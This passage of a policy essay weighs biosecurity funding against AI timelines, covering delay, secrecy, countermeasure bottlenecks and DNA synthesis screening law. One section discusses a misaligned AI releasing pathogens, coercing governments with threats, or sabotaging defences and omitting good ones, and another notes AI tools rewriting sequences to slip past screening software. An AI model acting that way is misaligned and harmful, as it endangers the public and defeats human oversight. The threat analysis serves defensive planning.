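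This result depends entirely on the multipliers, which Levin says may be totally wrong. They come from a funder's internal survey in 2024 that asked a slightly different question. With milder multipliers of 1.5, 1 and two thirds, the share before 2029 would be 24% instead of 44%.

By contrast, Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that if AI comes later, money and expertise have longer to grow, and people understand the problem better by the critical time. It compares full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. For reducing the risk that AI takes over, it concludes that experienced people who can start immediately should probably concentrate on the shorter end of a two-to-ten-year range, and funders on the longer end. With only a year or two left, there would be more money than people able to use it.

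The note also estimates how good the future would be if AI did not take over, since preventing a takeover is worth more if that future is better. Its two estimators put that future's value 30 to 50% higher for 2035 than for 2027. They add that they could easily have reached a different ranking on another day, so these percentages are weak evidence.

#### What carries over to biosecurity

Some of this applies directly to pandemics, because early arrival leaves less time for other funders to act. That effect should be counted in *s*, which should be the share of risk a grant removes beyond what would have happened anyway. If a government would have built the same stockpile by year 6, a philanthropist who pays for it now gets credit only for years 3 to 5. This credit falls from 5.2 points to 1.2 in a long period and stays at 0.4 in a short one. A planner who makes this correction and also triples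 the weight of early arrival because the problem is neglected counts the same effect twice.

Cotton-Barratt's logarithm fits research of unknown difficulty, such as making a model's safeguards hard to remove. It fits mask purchases poorly because the ten-millionth respirator protects roughly as well as the first, as long as an essential worker still needs it. The shortage of people that Forethought expects also matters less when money can go straight to a factory, although factories can only produce so much.

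Levin's other reason for focusing on early arrival is that we know more about a world two years away, including which companies will lead and who will govern. This knowledge matters for safeguards on AI models, which have to suit particular companies and systems. It matters much less for respirators and clean air, because the way people breathe won't change by 2040.

The idea of decision importance carries over least. Much of AI policy may depend on a few choices at critical moments, but the risk of an epidemic builds up year after year. So a planner should not use Levin's 44% as the chance of early arrival in the table above. At a constant 1% risk, using 44% would lead the planner to choose the stockpile, while using Levin's starting figure of 15% would lead to the building programme. Neither number is the probability that the vulnerable period will be short. Biosecurity does have some critical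 moments. For example, a legislature may take up a screening law only once in ten years, and a planner can account for this by giving the law a very long lead time if the chance is missed.

One of Forethought's estimates covers pandemics. Two estimators guessed the chance of avoiding catastrophes other than an AI takeover over about a century, with war and bioweapons chiefly in mind. For automation in 2027, 2035 and 2045, one guessed 97%, 96% and 95%, and the other 98.5%, 97% and 95.5%. The risk rises with a later date because people have more years in which to make such weapons, even though there is also more time to prepare. These guesses support the formula's implication that a long vulnerable period contains more risk to remove, so late arrival can deserve more of a biosecurity budget than its probability alone would suggest.

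A funder whose main concern is humanity's long-term survival also needs to adjust for the risk that AI destroys humanity. Preventing a fatal pandemic in 2028 achieves less if AI is likely to destroy humanity in 2029. But even if the chance of such a disaster were 40% under early arrival and 10% under late arrival, a pandemic averted in the early case would still count for two thirds as much as one averted in the late case. A health ministry counting deaths in the next few years can ignore this adjustment.

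A risk estimate may already account for early arrival. In *Ajeya's quick takes*, Cotra urges many generalists to move from AI safety to biosecurity because she considers it more neglected and sees more straightforward work to do there. She largely defers to Snyder-Beattie's risk estimate of 1 to 3%, which she says already accounts for his fairly short superintelligence timelines. Lowering that range because AI might arrive soon would discount it twice for the same reason.

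### What a delay is worth

Access controls often postpone a danger without removing it. In *Delay, Detect, Defend*, Esvelt argues that society should delay the misuse of pandemic agents while it builds systems that can detect them reliably and prevent nearly all infections. The value of a delay depends on what ends the vulnerable period.

If transformative AI will end the dangerous period on a fixed date, delaying the start by a year removes a year of risk. At a constant risk of 1% a year, a two-year delay averts 2 percentage points, whether the period would have lasted three years or 15. If the period instead lasts three years from whenever it begins, a two-year delay only postpones those years, and it helps only if someone uses the extra time. The stockpile, which works from year 3, would have covered only the last of the original three years. With the delay, it covers all three and averts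 1.2 percentage points instead of 0.4.

Toner's view of access limits is close to this second case. She calls the time between a capability's first appearance in leading models and its general availability an "adaptation buffer". She would lengthen this buffer where practical, but she mainly wants people to use it to build defences such as DNA screening, disease monitoring and stocks of protective equipment. She admits that very fast AI progress could make the buffer too short.

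The sharpest dispute is about secrecy. Biosecurity researchers sometimes withhold an *information hazard*, meaning true information that could help somebody do harm. One argument for relaxing this rule if powerful AI is close is that AI will soon work out the secret anyway, and openness would help defenders in the meantime.

That argument mixes up two effects. The first is that a shorter period of danger can make a delay less valuable. Suppose for simplicity that the whole 1% yearly risk depends on one secret. Keeping it for three years averts 3 percentage points of risk in a 15-year period and the same amount in a three-year period, where that is all the risk. A three-year delay therefore loses no value when the period shrinks. The value of a ten-year delay falls from 10 points to 3, because most of the delay now comes after the danger has passed. The second effect is that AI may shorten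 the delay itself. If it cuts three years of secrecy to one, the benefit falls to 1 point whether AI arrives early or late.

Early arrival is therefore a weak reason for publishing. Evidence that current models can already supply the information, or that publishing helps defenders, would be a much better one. If publishing brought the stockpile forward by a year, it would avert an extra 0.4 points under either arrival date. In this example, that would justify giving up less than five months of secrecy. A real secret accounts for only part of the risk, so the same benefit would justify giving up more secrecy, but the planner has to estimate how much case by case. AI could also make a leak worse by helping many more people understand and use what they read.

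The forum post *AIxBio looks pretty bad* judges that delay has "so far basically failed" as a strategy, that detection has gone fairly well, and that most of the important work is now in defence. If that is right, we should expect the next attempt at delay to remove a smaller share of the risk. But a year's delay would still be as valuable as before to anyone who found a way to get it, and defensive work needs the extra time most.

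### Protection that exists only on paper

The formula counts a measure's protection from the day the measure starts working, which is usually much later than its public announcement. Counting from the announcement can cause a large error. If a planner counted all three invented measures from year 1, the building programme would seem to avert 1.8 points in a three-year period, the stockpile 1.2 and the access control 1.1. The correct order is the reverse, and the building programme averts nothing in that period.

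Official figures don't always help correct this. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, found in *Public Health Preparedness* (2022) that the health department's reports on the Strategic National Stockpile did not explain the risks of holding less than the recommended amounts. Supplies also have to reach people, and GAO later recommended that the department define its agencies' responsibilities for running the stockpile and share them with the jurisdictions concerned. The department issued that guidance in July 2025, decades after the stockpile began.

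Upkeep is just as easy to forget, and the example favours the stockpile by assuming it removes 40% of the risk for 13 years. According to CDC's *Tips for Managing Personal Protective Equipment in Your Stockpile*, many disposable respirators have a shelf life of five years, and the parts of a reusable one may expire at different times. If the invented stockpile lasted five years and nobody replaced it, it would avert 2.0 points in the long period instead of 5.2. It would then not be the best choice at any probability of early arrival; the building programme would be best up to 81%, and the access control above that.

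The Federation of American Scientists argues that large static stockpiles of masks proved ineffective in the 2009 influenza pandemic and again in COVID-19. It proposes a rotating stock, in which older masks are used and new ones replace them. The estimated cost of a stockpile should include this rotation. Comparing only the initial purchase with the cost of maintaining an access control every year omits the stockpile's later costs, and will probably favor the stockpile as a result.

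## Setting aside work that advanced AI would soon do better

The calculation so far has assumed that people do the work. But if AI will soon be able to do a three-year project in a week, a funder who pays for it now may be wasting the money. Some people doubt that any biosecurity work is worth funding when transformative AI is close. They argue that an *aligned* AI, one that reliably does what people want, will solve the problem for us, while a misaligned AI will do so much damage that pandemics hardly matter. They also argue that in either case the world may change too much for today's plans to fit it.

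### Whether AI makes the work pointless

An aligned AI might well invent better vaccines than people can. But a vaccine protects nobody until a factory makes it, a regulator approves it and the public accepts it. HIV drugs work extremely well, but patients still go without them when governments stop paying for clinics. People also need protection in the years before the AI arrives.

The risk of a catastrophe from misaligned AI lowers the expected value of biosecurity work roughly in proportion to the catastrophe's probability. Cotra estimates a chance of about 20 to 30% that AI kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's future. Even if such an existential catastrophe erased everything a biosecurity project had achieved, the project would keep 70 to 80% of its expected value.

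The claim that the world will change too much to plan for is partly right, and is a good reason to avoid plans that depend on the details of 2040. But people tend to overestimate how completely a new technology will replace what came before. In 1951 Bertrand Russell expected nuclear weapons to lead to human extinction, a return to barbarism or a single world government by the end of the century. None of these happened, and conventional armies and treaties still mattered. Waiting for things to settle also means losing specialists, who find other jobs when nobody funds their field.

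All three arguments claim that AI *undercuts* biosecurity work, meaning that the work would achieve little. A separate claim is that AI *outweighs* it, meaning that the work would achieve as much as ever but the same money would do more good in AI safety. Refuting the first claim does not refute the second, which is the one that matters to a donor who can fund anything.

At the middle of Cotra's ranges, the risk is 25% from AI and 2% from biology, so a dollar spent on biosecurity must remove about 12 times as large a fraction of its risk to reduce total risk as much as a dollar spent on AI safety. That is a demanding requirement, but biosecurity could meet it if the field is as neglected as Cotra thinks.

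A health ministry or a foundation with a fixed biosecurity budget needs to know which of its projects AI will make less valuable, and by how much. AI may make some projects more valuable. For example, if lack of knowledge stops most would-be attackers today, controls on materials add little now but become much more valuable once AI supplies that knowledge.

### Danger before protection

*AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026), a LessWrong post, disagrees with people who instead want to speed up AI so that it can save us from engineered pandemics. It assumes that nobody today knows how to make a pathogen that would kill everyone. If ordinary research would supply that knowledge within a century, and AI compresses a century of research into ten years, the knowledge would arrive by 2036. This would happen even if every AI model refused to help with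 weapons, because general progress in biology would be enough.

Some researchers take a speed-up of that size seriously. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years, and they list new weapons of mass destruction among the resulting challenges.

The LessWrong post also argues that AI raises biological risk from the time it can accelerate research until it is powerful enough to end that risk. The post describes a trade-off, because this period is short only if AI improves extremely fast, which leaves people very little time to make sure that the AI itself is safe.

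Commenters objected that AI would also speed up the work of people who manage the risk. One pointed to Anthropic's Mythos, which can exploit and repair security flaws in software, so defenders who get it slightly early can repair the flaws first. The comparison doesn't carry over well to pandemics, because a software company can send a repair to a million computers overnight, while somebody has to manufacture and install a million air filters. Another commenter, who was hostile to the post in general, thought defenders would eventually win in computer security but wasn't assured of the same in biology, where mirror life could mean having to defend the whole ecosystem.

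A better objection is that governments and companies can steer AI as well as choose its speed, for instance by collecting data for defensive models first or by using AI to watch for outbreaks. The biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange told Robert Wiblin that this kind of defensive acceleration is the most robust response to AI-enabled biological threats and the least explored. Edward You, who worked on biosecurity policy at the FBI, argues in Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) that AI's contribution to solutions deserves at least as much attention as its threats. Steering might shorten the vulnerable period, but people would still need to make and install defenses.

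### How the vulnerable period could end

Carl Shulman, who studies the long-run effects of advanced AI, gives the most detailed optimistic picture. In *Envisioning a world immune to global catastrophic biological risks* (2020), he considered what it would take to give whole populations something like the protection of a BSL-4 laboratory, the highest biosafety level, where workers wear pressurised suits and powerful filters clean the air.

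Such laboratories cost $700 to $1,200 per square foot to build. At $1,000 a square foot, giving 340 million Americans 100 square feet each, roughly the living space of the average Indian, would cost $34 trillion, more than the United States produces in a year. Mass production would cut the price several-fold, but growing food under the same conditions would raise it again. Shulman guessed that some rich countries could manage it with years of warning and a mobilisation on the scale of the Second World War, but they would not do it in response to a speculative threat.

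AI and robotics could change this by making societies hundreds of times richer. A country that rich might seal its buildings just for nicer air, while robots did the jobs that require someone on site. Shulman therefore thinks that biological risk could eventually fall to nearly zero, but that humanity has to get through a limited "time of perils" first.

How soon this could happen depends on how fast machines can build more machines. In 80,000 Hours' 2024 interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman says that companies can copy AI workers instantly, so physical equipment becomes the main limit on growth. He thinks that limit is fairly loose, since solar panels already generate as much energy as it took to make them in less than a year. Local planning rules might not delay growth for long either, because places that allow construction, as Dubai has, would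 become enormously rich, and rival governments would fear falling behind. But he also says that bioweapons could be very effective for a period before defences expand enough to make them irrelevant.

A funder can use Shulman's argument to cut spending on benefits expected in 2050. It is no reason to skip protection for 2028.

### Finding the bottleneck

A funder can ask which parts of each project take the most time. AI first speeds up thinking work, such as reading, designing, coding and analysing. It does less, at least initially, to speed up factories, clinical trials, legislation, distribution and the building of public trust.

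Let *T* be the time a project would take people working without AI, and *a* the share of that time they spend thinking. If AI makes the thinking *k* times as fast and changes nothing else, the project takes

*T′* = *T*(*a*/*k* + 1 − *a*)

Suppose that in two years AI makes thinking ten times as fast. A four-year software project that is 90% thinking would then take about nine months, while a four-year factory project that is 10% thinking would still take more than three and a half years.

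The case for waiting is strongest for research that consists mostly of engineering. A spacecraft launched towards another star today might be overtaken by a faster one launched 15 years later, and the same can happen with some software. In one hypothetical project, a team that waits two years and then uses AI finishes in year 2.8, while a team that starts now and never uses AI finishes in year 4. David Africa goes further in a note on AI safety research, arguing that as the cost of carrying out research falls, funders should stop paying for implementation capacity and instead back senior researchers who are good at choosing directions.

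However, a research team, unlike a spacecraft, can adopt better tools halfway through. If the software team starts now, it will have done half the work when the AI arrives and will finish in year 2.4. Waiting therefore delays the result by a little under five months and saves about 1.6 years of salaries. The same wait delays the factory by almost two years.

Postponing a project mainly saves money, so it makes sense when that money can buy something more urgent. In this example, the funder should spend the money for software salaries on the factory and return to the software later.

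Africa also stresses that it matters whether anyone can easily verify the result. AI can try thousands of candidate proteins if a laboratory can test each one in days. But even a very capable AI could not establish by next month what a lamp does to people's eyes over ten years, although it might find indirect evidence.

The formula understates AI's benefits because AI will also help with some of the slow steps. It can draft permit applications, find trial volunteers and keep a factory running smoothly. Politics is more complicated because opponents get the same help. A campaigner can use AI to draft a screening bill in an afternoon, but a lobbyist can use it to draft objections, and the legislature still has to find time for a vote.

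### Vaccines and drugs

Medical countermeasures need both kinds of work. COVID-19 vaccine makers had candidates within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence, partly because two decades of research on related viruses had shown which viral protein to use. The first authorisation still took 326 days. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved about a week at most.

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, aims in its *100 Days Mission* to have countermeasures ready for use across whole populations within 100 days of recognising a threat. CEPI thinks this is possible for relatives of well-studied viruses but allows 200 or 300 days for unfamiliar ones, where scientists may need months to work out what the vaccine should target.

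AI could help most with these unfamiliar pathogens. Suppose developers would need 250 days, including 90 for design. If AI did the design ten times as fast, they would need 169 days. That is a large improvement, but if nothing slows the outbreak, one that begins with 100 infections and doubles every week reaches two million by day 100 and nearly two billion by day 169.

This is why *The Four Pillars*, a proposal for defending against even the most sophisticated engineered pathogens, treats medical countermeasures as a rapid response that supplements protective equipment, physical barriers and early detection. According to the proposal, those other three are also especially neglected and tractable. Respirators can protect people during the weeks that vaccine makers need to produce a vaccine.

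Antibodies might offer a faster route. In 2025 David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington used AI to design antibodies that attach to chosen spots on a target. Doctors could give people mRNA instructions for making such an antibody, so that protection wouldn't depend on the immune system learning to produce its own. Moderna has tested this approach in people, using mRNA for an antibody against the chikungunya virus. The modified antibody had a half-life of 69 days.

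An antibody can attach to a virus without stopping it, so laboratories have to check each candidate. Viruses also change, and Omicron and its descendants eventually made every single-antibody treatment that regulators had authorised for COVID-19 ineffective. A better design tool would help with both problems, but each new design would still need safety data and somewhere to make it.

In *Resilient Biosecurity in the Era of AI-Enabled Bioweapons*, Feldman and Feldman (2025) call for fast experimental validation, factories that can switch products, and regulators who can keep pace with AI. AI will be slowest to supply these parts of the system by itself, so they are the right parts to fund early. It would also be cheap to agree in advance which warning signs trigger the release of emergency money. The United States has no such agreement for a frightening new pathogen, so officials would spend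 the first weeks arguing.

American funding has been erratic. For 2026 the Trump administration proposed cutting $361 million, or about 36%, from the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which pays companies to develop countermeasures, and $100 million from Project BioShield, which buys the finished products. Congress instead raised both budgets slightly. But Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, pulled $500 million from BARDA's work on mRNA vaccines. By the bottleneck test, this was a poor place to save, because mRNA is one of the quickest ways to turn a computer design into something a doctor can inject.

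Investors have backed new companies that apply AI to biodefence. Valthos, which wants to supply governments with software for dealing with biological threats, has raised $30 million, and Red Queen Bio has raised $15 million to design treatments. Their success will make it less useful for a philanthropist to fund another design tool.

AI may produce many excellent designs for countermeasures against unfamiliar threats, but it is less clear who will contract to buy them before an outbreak. Governments are the obvious customers, but they tend to buy protection against the last attack. After the anthrax letters of 2001, annual US biodefence spending rose from about $700 million to $4 billion within a year. A congressional investigation in 2021 found that anthrax vaccine had taken nearly half of the Strategic National Stockpile's budget over the previous decade. A funder worried about countermeasures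 could do more by paying for standing trial networks, or by guaranteeing to buy from a flexible factory, than by paying for more design.

### If a misaligned AI is the attacker

The attacker could also be an AI rather than a person. In one ending of the "AI 2027" scenario, a misaligned AI uses engineered pathogens to kill most of humanity in 2030. If that could happen, respirators and clean air might be useful even in the disaster that supposedly makes them irrelevant.

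Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks they would be. In *My response to AI 2027* (Vitalik, 2025), he guesses that better air could cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, telling people immediately when they are infected could cut it threefold, and a modest boost to the immune system could cut it 1.5-fold. Together, these would reduce spread 18-fold, just enough to stop even measles from growing, since each person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. But if cleaner air cut spread only twofold, the total reduction would be ninefold and measles would still spread.

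Buterin does not expect people to win such a conflict cleanly, but he thinks a high chance of partial failure might deter an AI that already holds a powerful position from attacking. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Shulman raises the possibility that an AI would try to coerce governments by threatening to release a pathogen. Protection could also weaken such threats, because governments would have less reason to give in.

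Buterin says this would work only if the AI does not control the people or systems that run physical security, cannot hack every country's defences at once, and does not control information so thoroughly that nobody wants to defend themselves.

Kokotajlo (2025), who helped write "AI 2027", doubts that these conditions would hold. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, he grants that careful preparation could foil any particular strategy, including bioweapons, but expects a superintelligent AI to find another one or sabotage the preparations. In the same discussion, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski points out that AI would be developing most of the defences by then, so a misaligned AI could make bad ones.

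Tom Davidson, who also studies AI takeover, is more hopeful. He suggests that a company could ask human experts to list promising defences and grow suspicious if the AI left out a good one. Kokotajlo replies that people would argue endlessly about whether an omission was sinister or just a difference of opinion. His objection seems right for subtle research choices, but less convincing for masks and filters, which people already know how to make and test.

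This dispute points to an advantage of physical defences that the bottleneck test leaves out. An AI that starts sabotaging research in 2029 can't undermine a filter that people designed, checked and installed in 2027. A funder who takes this threat seriously should build early, keep designs simple enough for people to inspect, and avoid connecting equipment to a network that an AI could switch off. Kokotajlo and Buterin agree that if advanced AI arrives later, there will be more time to do this.

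The benefit is hard to estimate, but it may not be negligible. Cotra says that the 1 to 3% biological risk probably leaves out misaligned AIs using bioweapons, so this protection would add to any reduction in that risk. If we take her AI risk as 25%, and suppose that pathogens are essential to one in ten AI catastrophes and that physical defences prevent one in ten of those, the defences would avert a quarter of a percentage point of existential risk. Removing an eighth of a 2% biological risk would avert the same amount. Both one-in-ten figures are guesses, and the second could easily be far too high, because an AI that can see the defences can choose another weapon. It is safer to treat this benefit as a bonus from measures already worth buying than as a reason to buy them.

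### What to fund now and what to postpone

| Work | What takes the time | When to fund it |
|---|---|---|
| Software to spot unfamiliar pathogens in sequencing data | Coding and analysis | Mostly later |
| Collecting samples to test that software on | The calendar, since nobody can go back and sample 2027 | Now |
| New AI tools for designing antibodies | Design and quick laboratory checks | Later, or leave it to companies |
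| Trial networks and flexible vaccine factories | Recruitment, construction and approval | Now |
| Broad literature reviews | Reading and writing | Later |
| Long-term safety studies of far-UVC | Years of exposure | Now |
| Respirator stockpiles | Manufacture and distribution | Now |
| A law on DNA synthesis screening | Negotiation and votes | Now |

A single project often includes some work worth doing now and some worth leaving to AI. Someone developing a new air-cleaning device could build a rough version and start the safety study now, then leave AI to make the device cheaper and quieter.

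Some analysis also can't wait, because manufacturing can't start without it. If an engineer spends two weeks comparing respirators now and picks a decent model, the first million masks could be in a warehouse before 2028, when an AI might be able to compare every respirator on the market far better.

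## Screening gene synthesis orders

Most biologists buy genes from companies by submitting a sequence online, and the DNA arrives days later. Someone who wanted to build a virus from its published sequence would usually need the same service, so the company has a chance to stop them.

IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) makes a detailed case for using that chance. Staff at Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, wrote it for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. They spent months comparing synthetic DNA with more than 200 other things a government might control, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising. A DNA order includes the customer's name and the sequence they want, while an order for pipettes reveals little about what the buyer plans to do. Buyers can often substitute one laboratory product for another, but gene-length DNA is hard to make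 at home. Only about 200 companies sell it, a third of them in China and a quarter in the United States. Sentinel Bio funds work on screening, so it has a stake in the paper's conclusion.

### From order to delivery

Screening starts with software that compares the ordered sequence with a database of *sequences of concern*, stretches of DNA or RNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains that the software compares both the genetic letters and the protein they encode, so that it can recognise a similar protein even when the letters differ. If the closest match is a sequence of concern, the software flags the order. *Beyond sequence similarity* calls this test limited because it can rule out only known dangers and their close variants. The software also flags some harmless orders, because dangerous organisms have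 many genes that do no damage.

The company also checks the customer. Its staff confirm that the person and institution exist and that the stated research makes sense, for instance by looking at publications, affiliations and sanctions lists.

A flagged order then goes to a human reviewer. A match does not prove bad intent, since a vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus. The reviewer can ask what the DNA is for and who will use it. According to US government guidance, summarised in ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, companies should verify every recipient of a sequence of concern, and everyone involved should record each transfer.

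Finally, the company ships or refuses the order, and reports the customer to the authorities if it is still suspicious. Even if the company ships the order, its records may help investigators trace the buyer later.

Free software can check thousands of letters of DNA a second, but each manual check of a customer costs about $14. IFP cites a study in which AI assistance cut this to $1.18 and was at least as accurate. A gene-length order typically costs $70 to $210, so a manual check could add up to a fifth to the price, and an AI-assisted check less than 2%.

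### Machines that print DNA in the laboratory

A *benchtop synthesiser* makes DNA in the user's own laboratory. The company that sold the machine may never learn what the owner prints, so somebody has to screen the buyer at the time of sale, and the machine has to screen each job.

Few laboratories own a benchtop DNA synthesizer today, and the machines are still limited but improving. IFP's *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* argues that cryptography could allow secure screening even on machines with no internet connection, and proposes a scheme to certify the machines' security. Building these protections into new machines is much easier than adding them to thousands already in use. Yet Sentinel Bio knows of nobody who works full-time on the problem.

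### The American policy of November 2026

American rules have developed slowly. In 2006, a federal advisory board recommended that the government focus on the point where customers order DNA. The first official guidance followed in 2010 and was voluntary (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). A 2024 framework told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen, but a company could qualify by publishing a statement that it complied, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Key Policies*. Independent testers later found poor screening at some companies that said they screened.

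On 5 November 2026, 15 months after President Trump's deadline, the White House replaced that framework with the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes the policy's main requirements. Researchers with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen orders of 50 or more bases (genetic letters) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also verify customers' identities, report flagged orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must block any job that verified software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

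NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test suppliers by posing as an attacker. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years. The violation can also count against their whole institution.

The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days and will be fully in force in October 2027. Wang (2026) reports several scientists' reactions in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of a story in *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford University regards the move from voluntary to verified screening as real progress. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also welcomes it, but points out that it covers only federally funded researchers and leaves out pieces shorter than 50 bases, which people can join into longer ones.

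The funding limit is the more serious weakness. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* reports that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens receives no federal money. That figure understates the gap, because somebody planning an attack doesn't need a federal grant. The policy will affect that person mainly if suppliers decide to screen all their customers, as Esvelt hopes. Some probably will, because one system for everyone is simpler than two, but a supplier that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

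Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries about the machines that laboratories already own. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy them back or exchange them but doesn't require it. She also notes that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch, and that the policy applies only in the United States. She would put more money into vaccines, hospital readiness and other preparations that help in any pandemic.

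Endy's main concern is that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and no assurance of money. The policy itself makes NIST's duties depend on available funding. NIST does have earlier work to build on. EBRC (2025), a consortium of engineering biologists, reported that a NIST set of test sequences worked well and that companies generally accepted its standards for passing and failing. EBRC also wanted the government to fund NIST and to define dangerous sequences by the harm they could do, which a list of regulated organisms captures only roughly.

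### Rules for everyone else

Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, compare the measures that would reach beyond federally funded science.

| Where | Measure | Who would have to screen | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act | Every company selling to American customers | Introduced in January 2026 |
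| European Union | Biotech Act | Every business making or selling synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Proposed in December 2025, adoption expected in 2027 |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Private as well as public suppliers | Stalled over its rules on genetic modification |
| United Kingdom | Official screening guidance | Nobody, because it is voluntary | Published in October 2024 |

Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, sponsor the American bill. The Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* says the bill would also set up audits and simulated attacks on screening systems. The House has its own bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197, and legislators in California and New York have introduced state versions.

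NTI wants Congress to combine the two federal bills and pass the result early in the session that begins in January 2027. The law would give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules.

Compulsory screening has unusually broad support. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed a letter calling for it, as did leaders of companies that make DNA, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The DNA companies have a commercial reason to sign, since those that screen orders now compete with rivals that save money by not screening. But Congress has been passing very few laws, and Mehta and Hopkins warn that disputes over committee jurisdiction can block even bipartisan bills.

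The European proposal has the clearest penalties, with fines of up to 5% of a company's annual worldwide revenue. Britain relies for now on DSIT's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*, although the government has since named compulsory screening as a priority. China has more suppliers of gene-length DNA than any other country but no national screening policy. Some of its largest suppliers, including BGI, belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a voluntary industry group whose members agree to screen orders. The consortium had 40 members in ten countries in 2025, according to *Protecting DNA Data Storage* (Diggans of Twist Bioscience, 2025).

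National rules can influence suppliers in other countries. American customers buy 30 to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, so foreign suppliers have a reason to meet American standards. Sentinel Bio spoke to a German supplier that had adopted better screening software because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants.

### How many companies need to screen

Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030 are that more than 80% of companies supplying DNA or benchtop synthesis machines screen both orders and customers, and that 90% of suppliers correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants DNA to stay cheap and easy for honest customers to buy, and attackers to be unable to tell which companies would let a dangerous order through.

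The world is probably a long way from the first target, but nobody has published a good measurement. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, report that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify. That total is much larger than IFP's 200, probably because it includes suppliers of shorter pieces. Some of the remaining suppliers may screen without saying so, which is what Sentinel Bio would want.

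Sentinel Bio argues that careful suppliers are still useful even if one supplier is careless, because an attacker can't be sure of finding the careless one and risks a police investigation with each attempt. Its staff compare this to LoJack, a hidden transmitter that let American police track stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced it, though fewer than 2% of cars had one. The comparison is encouraging but overstates the case for screening, because car thieves steal repeatedly and so are likely to be caught eventually, while an attacker needs to succeed only once.

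Sentinel Bio and the biotechnologist Rocco Casagrande built a model of an attacker who chooses a supplier, may get caught, and may try again. A simplified version shows what matters. Let *c* be the share of companies that screen, *e* the share of dangerous orders those companies catch, and *d* the share of caught orders that end the attempt, through arrest or discouragement. If the attacker picks suppliers at random, the chance of stopping them is

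*ced* / (1 − *ce*(1 − *d*))

The table assumes that companies that screen catch 90% of dangerous orders.

| Companies that screen | Attackers stopped if 10% of caught orders end the attempt | If 50% do | If 90% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 10% | 16% |
| 50% | 8% | 29% | 42% |
| 80% | 20% | 56% | 70% |
| 100% | 47% | 82% | 89% |

Screening achieves little when coverage is patchy, and each further increase in coverage helps more than the last. Sentinel Bio's fuller model has a similar pattern, with the largest improvements once coverage passes 50 or 60%. This is a strong argument for laws requiring screening, since persuading companies one at a time may never bring coverage to that level.

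Reporting refused orders matters as much as coverage. At 80% coverage, screening stops only 20% of attackers if refusals rarely lead to further action, and 70% if they nearly always do. Refusing an order without reporting it mostly sends the customer to another supplier. The American policy's requirement to report flagged orders may therefore be one of its most valuable parts, provided that the FBI follows up the reports.

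The calculation assumes that the attacker doesn't know which suppliers screen orders. Sentinel Bio opposes public lists of companies that screen because attackers could use them to identify those that don't. But the new American policy needs something close to such a list, because researchers have to know which suppliers are certified. A law requiring every supplier to screen would remove most of this conflict.

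### How long screening will keep working

Sequence comparison is the part of screening most exposed to AI. AI protein design tools can rewrite a dangerous sequence to look less like the original, and a 2025 study in *Science* showed that screening software missed some of these rewritten sequences. The software's makers patched it. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) then tested four screening tools in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* and found that the patched versions did much better, although some remained weaker than others. Several of the researchers work for companies that sell DNA or screening software. Outsiders can't easily check the result because the researchers have restricted access to the data, which could help an attacker.

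A laboratory experiment with harmless proteins was also reassuring, because the rewritten versions did not reliably keep working. But Wittmann and colleagues expect sequence comparison to become less effective as design tools improve. Its likely successor would predict what a sequence does instead of checking what it resembles. No such method was ready for routine use when they wrote, and they were unsure whether one could ever work on very short sequences.

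Sentinel Bio sounds more worried about screening in its progress report than in the strategy it published five months earlier. In the report, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) call the American policy a big step towards their targets, but say that gene-length screening is no longer enough on its own because methods for joining short pieces of DNA have improved. They add that many current screening procedures may need more patches because of AI agents. They are responding with work on shorter sequences, benchtop machines and better algorithms, and are prepared to lower the priority of screening if it becomes much less robust.

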